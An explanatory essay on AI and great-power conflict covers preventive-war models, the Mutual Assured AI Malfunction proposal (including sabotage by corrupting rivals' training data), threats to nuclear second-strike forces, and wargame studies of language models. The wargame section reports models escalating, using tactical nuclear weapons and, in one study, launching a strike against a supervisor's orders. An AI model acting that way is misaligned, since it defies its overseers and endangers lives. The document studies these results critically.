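War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so it is puzzling that rational governments ever fight. The political scientist James Fearon gave two main explanations in 1995. One is hidden information. Each side knows its own strength best and has a reason to exaggerate it, so the two may disagree about who would win. The other is a *commitment problem*, which Robert Powell later developed further. A state that is losing ground might accept a fair deal today, but its rising rival can't guarantee to keep the deal once it is strong enough to demand more. The declining state may then start a *preventive* war, to stop its rival from becoming stronger. (A *pre-emptive* attack is different, because it tries to beat an attack that seems imminent.)

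Suppose a declining state and its rival dispute a prize worth 1. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. War today is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the declining state. If it waits, the two sides will settle later, when its chance of winning has fallen. If they equally divide the 0.2 that they save by not fighting, the declining state's share of the prize will equal its chance of winning at that time.

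| Situation | Chance of winning later | Value of war now | Value of waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decline | 45% | 0.4 | 0.45 | Peace |
| Sudden decline | 20% | 0.4 | 0.2 | Attack |
| Sudden decline, and war costs each side 0.4 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.2 | Peace |

The declining state attacks when its chance of winning would fall by more than the cost of war. In the first row, the chance falls by 0.05 and war costs 0.1, so the state waits. In the second row, the chance falls by 0.3, so the state attacks. The rising state could prevent the attack by immediately handing over something worth 0.2. A promise to hand it over later wouldn't help, because by then the rising state would have no reason to keep the promise.

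The loss from a nuclear war would be far greater than the 0.4 in the last row, so a state that expects nuclear retaliation has a strong reason to accept even a steep decline.

### Gradual and abrupt gains from compute

Pruet and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI without a formal model. In their scenario, one country leads in AI and can either race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can either attack the leader's AI projects or wait. If AI improves gradually as resources grow, the follower loses more by attacking than by waiting (first row of the table). If AI improves abruptly as resources grow, the follower has a much stronger reason to attack (second row). In both cases, the leader is unlikely to give up its lead just to reassure its rival, because AI also benefits the leader's economy.

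Pruet and colleagues add an intermediate case, "spiky AI", which is extraordinarily capable in a few areas, such as cyber operations. Such AI should frighten the follower only if an advantage in one of those areas could decide a war.

The follower has to guess which case it faces. If it thinks the probability of a sudden decline is *q*, waiting is worth 0.45 − 0.25*q*, which is less than 0.4 once *q* exceeds 0.2. It could therefore attack even if it thought a slow decline was nearly four times as likely as a sudden one. Hidden models and algorithms make this worse, because the leader can't easily prove that no breakthrough is coming. Pruet and colleagues make the related point that a country is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond.

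The evidence so far suggests that gains are gradual. Playing strength in Hex and success in the AI Security Institute's cyber tests both rose fairly smoothly with computing power. New weapons also take time to build. In the earlier missile example, testing and production still took six years even when design was instant, and a rival could respond during that time. However, Pruet and colleagues observe that the leading models have tended to improve in many areas at once. The first country to reach one important threshold may therefore be the first to reach several, and many moderate gains could add up to a large one.

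An abrupt shift seems most plausible in cyber operations, where an army can use a new program on the day it is finished. Such a shift might not give the army a *decisive advantage*, a lead so large that a rival can no longer resist effectively. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents without affecting their nuclear deterrents, perhaps by using a cyberweapon that wrecked their power grids and other infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome their nuclear forces as well. Only a strategic monopoly would be decisive against a nuclear power, since a country without electricity in its cities may still be able to launch its missiles.

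### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of Scale AI, argued that major powers would not let a rival build *superintelligence*, which they define as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that controlled it could dominate everyone else, and a rival that lost control of it would put everyone in danger. In their view, other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this might not try to build it. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the *mutual assured destruction* of the Cold War, in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

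Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading the messages of a rival's AI developers |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data so that the model performs poorly |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power supply |
| Physical attack | Firing missiles at a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider conflict | Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

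*Superintelligence Strategy* presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a description of the present as well as a proposal, because data centres are already vulnerable. According to the paper, owners can't currently defend above-ground sites from hypersonic missiles. Building data centres underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could still sabotage them through insiders or hackers.

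Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. These cases show that people consider preventive attacks, but also that governments can decide to live with a rival's new weapon.

Sabotage may be more tempting than war because it brings smaller losses. In the last row of the preventive-war table, waiting was worth 0.2 and war 0.1. Suppose sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of turning the sudden decline into a slow one, which would make waiting worth 0.45, and that the victim's retaliation would reduce the follower's payoff by 0.05. Sabotage is then worth 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.30, more than either waiting or war. If retaliation reduced the payoff by more than 0.15, the follower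 would do better to wait.

#### Objections and replies

MAIM needs a clear red line, and AI development doesn't offer an obvious one. A nuclear test is a single event that seismometers can detect, but a company can hand over its AI research to AI systems one task at a time. A model trained to write software may also be good at breaking into it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states should clarify the escalation ladder in advance and use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. That would help, but rivals would first have to agree on which projects were dangerous, and the leading state would have a strong incentive to call its own project ordinary.

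Detection is also difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues think espionage is easy now, since one unknown flaw in Slack or an iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also suggest that AI inspectors could one day examine a site's code and report only whether it broke the rules. But they want AI developers to protect their models much better from thieves, which would also keep out foreign spies. A government that could no longer monitor a rival's project might assume the worst about it.

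Another weakness of covert sabotage as a deterrent is that the target may not recognize it as an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in cyberattacks that leave few signs, because training runs often go wrong anyway. But a developer that blames a bad result on a software bug has lost time without learning that its rival is willing to attack. Repeated open attacks would make that willingness clearer, but at a greater risk of war.

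Developers might also spread their computing over many sites. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, the computing needed for a given level of performance falls to an eighth in two years, so a project that fills a site of 100,000 chips today would then need only 12,500. Developers can also copy a finished model to other places, so sabotage has to come early. Hendrycks and colleagues expect inspections to become more important as AI development becomes less centralised. But inspectors would need access to far more places, and a government might refuse to let them into its secret laboratories.

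Finally, the victim might retaliate, and an attack on the American or Chinese mainland would be far more dangerous than Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing this danger by preparing cyberattacks as an alternative to missiles and by building data centres far from cities. They also favour agreements not to fortify data centres, similar to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable.

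These measures would make MAIM safer, but they wouldn't remove the pressure to act early. A country with secure nuclear forces can absorb an attack and then retaliate, so it doesn't need to hurry, but sabotage works only before a rival succeeds, so a country that waits for better information may lose its chance. MAIM is more convincing as a prediction that great powers will spy on and sabotage each other's AI projects than as a description of a stable balance. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect it to last for decades, but they hope it would buy time for states to agree on ways to verify what their rivals are doing.

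### Could AI undermine second-strike capability?

*Second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked, keeps the cost of war in the model very high. If AI let one country destroy another's nuclear forces before they could be used, preventive war between nuclear powers might look worthwhile.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways AI could weaken a country's ability to retaliate after a first strike. It might reveal the country's submarines, locate all of its mobile missile launchers, or make the attacker's missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survived. Pruet and colleagues explain how submarines might become detectable. A steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive to such disturbances. Today's superconductors need intense cooling, which makes them awkward to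 use at sea. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though as of February 2026 nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

The range of magnetic sensors is hard to increase because the disturbance from a submarine's hull shrinks roughly with the cube of the distance. A sensor must be eight times as sensitive to detect the same submarine twice as far away, and a thousand times as sensitive to detect it at 10 kilometres instead of 1. At that sensitivity, waves, seabed rocks and solar activity can produce disturbances larger than the submarine's. Software can remove some of this noise, but the submarine's signal may still be too weak to detect. Even with a 10-kilometre range, covering the North Atlantic would take about 130,000 sensors, according to the earlier calculation.

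An attacker also has to destroy almost all of the enemy's nuclear forces at once. If it has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each of ten submarines, and these chances are independent, it has only a 35 per cent chance of sinking them all. With a 99 per cent chance for each, it still fails about one time in ten. A single surviving Columbia-class submarine would carry 16 missiles, each with room for several warheads. The attacker would have to track every submarine until its weapons arrived, while also hitting silos, bombers and launchers, and it could never rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy.

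These calculations may understate the risk, because the chances of sinking each submarine aren't independent. A sensor that can find one submarine can probably find others of the same design, so the attacker's chance of sinking all ten might be closer to 90 per cent than to 35. Small forces are also more exposed than large ones. Britain and France each rely on keeping at least one missile submarine at sea, so an attacker might need to find only one or two. Missile defences would add to the danger. If a first strike destroyed 950 of a country's 1,000 warheads and defences stopped 90 per cent of the rest, five would get through. Five nuclear explosions would still be a catastrophe, which should deter any government that is thinking clearly.

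For large nuclear powers, the case against a disarming strike currently seems stronger than the case for one. AI will probably make nuclear forces harder to hide, but an attacker would need several breakthroughs, time to deploy them, and extraordinary confidence that they would all work on the first try.

A government that expects new sensors to make its submarines visible might build more submarines or improve its decoys, which would take years. It would be quicker to keep its missiles on higher alert, plan to launch as soon as it detected an attack, or delegate launch authority to local commanders. These steps make an accidental war more likely, and a government could take them long before the sensors work, or even if they never do.

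### Experiments on speed and escalation

In a wargame that RAND reported in 2020, people played governments whose forces included AI and autonomous systems. According to RAND's summary, republished in DefenceTalk's *Future of War* (2020), the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to show resolve, which is an odd signal because such settings are hard to see. RAND concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. The study was exploratory, and while it shows how machine speed might cause escalation, a wargame can't show how often that would happen in a real crisis.

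Language models then made it possible to run many simulated crises without human players. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Copies of a model controlled eight invented countries over 14 simulated days and could trade, negotiate, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the results. Every model escalated by a statistically significant amount at first, although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones and nuclear strikes were rare. These models are very old, but a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar problems in 12 later models. Better reasoning didn't remove the problems, and in some simulations a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

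#### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more detailed experiment with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken all three. The models led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all.

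In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced what they intended to do. They then secretly chose from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the choice didn't have to match the announcement. Occasionally the simulation replaced a move with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side whose move was replaced knew it was accidental.

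| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Share of games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The university's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives that figure for nuclear threats, but Payne reports it for actual use as well. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases began with extreme moves by GPT-5.2 that accidents made worse. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

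In Payne's games, nuclear threats and strikes usually failed to make an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves for which a response could be observed. Credibility didn't guarantee safety either. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had more nuclear power than its opponents, and they rated it highly credible, but they kept advancing because it had reliably held back. When a deadline made defeat certain, GPT-5.2 escalated sharply, and opponents that relied on its earlier restraint lost.

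In every game about a rising and a declining power, the models also discussed acting before the balance shifted, which is how the declining state reasons in the preventive-war model. This is weak evidence that they would do so unprompted, because the scenario included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that made the more escalatory move generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a side that gained enough territory won. A model that used nuclear weapons may simply have been playing the game well. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the effect of deadlines is hard to isolate because they came with particular scenarios. The most useful result is probably that a model that seems cautious in one test can become aggressive when the framing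 changes.

#### A larger test with less escalation

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, tested more models in a much simpler way. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences about the danger. Eight models answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

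Between 8 and 23 per cent of the models' answers about escalation involved threatening or using nuclear weapons, depending on the model, and less than 2 per cent involved actual use. The average rate of threat or use was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States, a difference that may partly reflect the countries' real nuclear policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

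The answers were also inconsistent. All five attempts at the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once could not tell that the next answer might be very different.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 32 decisions across the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 48 per cent of games would include it. That is still well below 95 per cent, and Payne's rules, scenarios and longer interactions could explain much of the difference. Neither study compares the models with people given the same tasks, so neither can show that AI would be more dangerous than a human adviser. Jensen and colleagues' test also leaves out options such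 as consulting allies or asking for more information, which a good adviser might well suggest.

### Do faster decisions deter?

Scale AI argued in a 2026 paper that speed can prevent war. It said deterrence once depended on the certainty of overwhelming force and now depends on "decision advantage". By its reasoning, an enemy should see less point in attacking if it knows that US forces can see the battlefield more clearly and change their plans in real time. The company compared this to a chess player who makes three moves for each one by the opponent. Scale AI sells software meant to provide this advantage, and it offered no test of whether the advantage would deter anyone.

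Faster decision-making could deter attackers who hope to win before anyone can react. A state might plan to seize an island in 48 hours because its opponent needs 72 hours to agree on a response. If AI cuts that to 12 hours, the plan no longer works, provided the opponent's ships and aircraft are close enough to act on the decision. In this case, speed helps the defender and gives it no reason to strike first.

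But the improvement deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about it, and planning software is no easier to observe than other software. Speed also helps an attacker at least as much as a defender. A slower country that expects to be outmanoeuvred may attack while it can still achieve surprise, or give its own machines more authority. Pruet and colleagues list escalation spirals among the possible results of faster decisions, and players in RAND's wargame experienced something similar.

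Diplomacy needs time as well. In October 1962 President Kennedy and his advisers spent six days deciding how to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba. On the first day most of the advisers favoured an air strike, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which left room to negotiate. US officials didn't know that Soviet forces on the island already had tactical nuclear weapons. A system that acted on the advisers' first opinion and attacked within minutes could have started a nuclear war.

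Faster staff work could also give leaders more time to think. Suppose a crisis allows 24 hours for a response and the staff needs 20 to prepare options, leaving four for discussion and diplomacy. If AI does the staff work in two hours, leaders have 22. But if the enemy's forces also become faster and the crisis allows only six hours, leaders again have only four. Speed is therefore much safer for preparing decisions than for carrying them out, and it's safest for a country whose nuclear forces can survive an attack, because its leaders can wait without losing the ability to retaliate.
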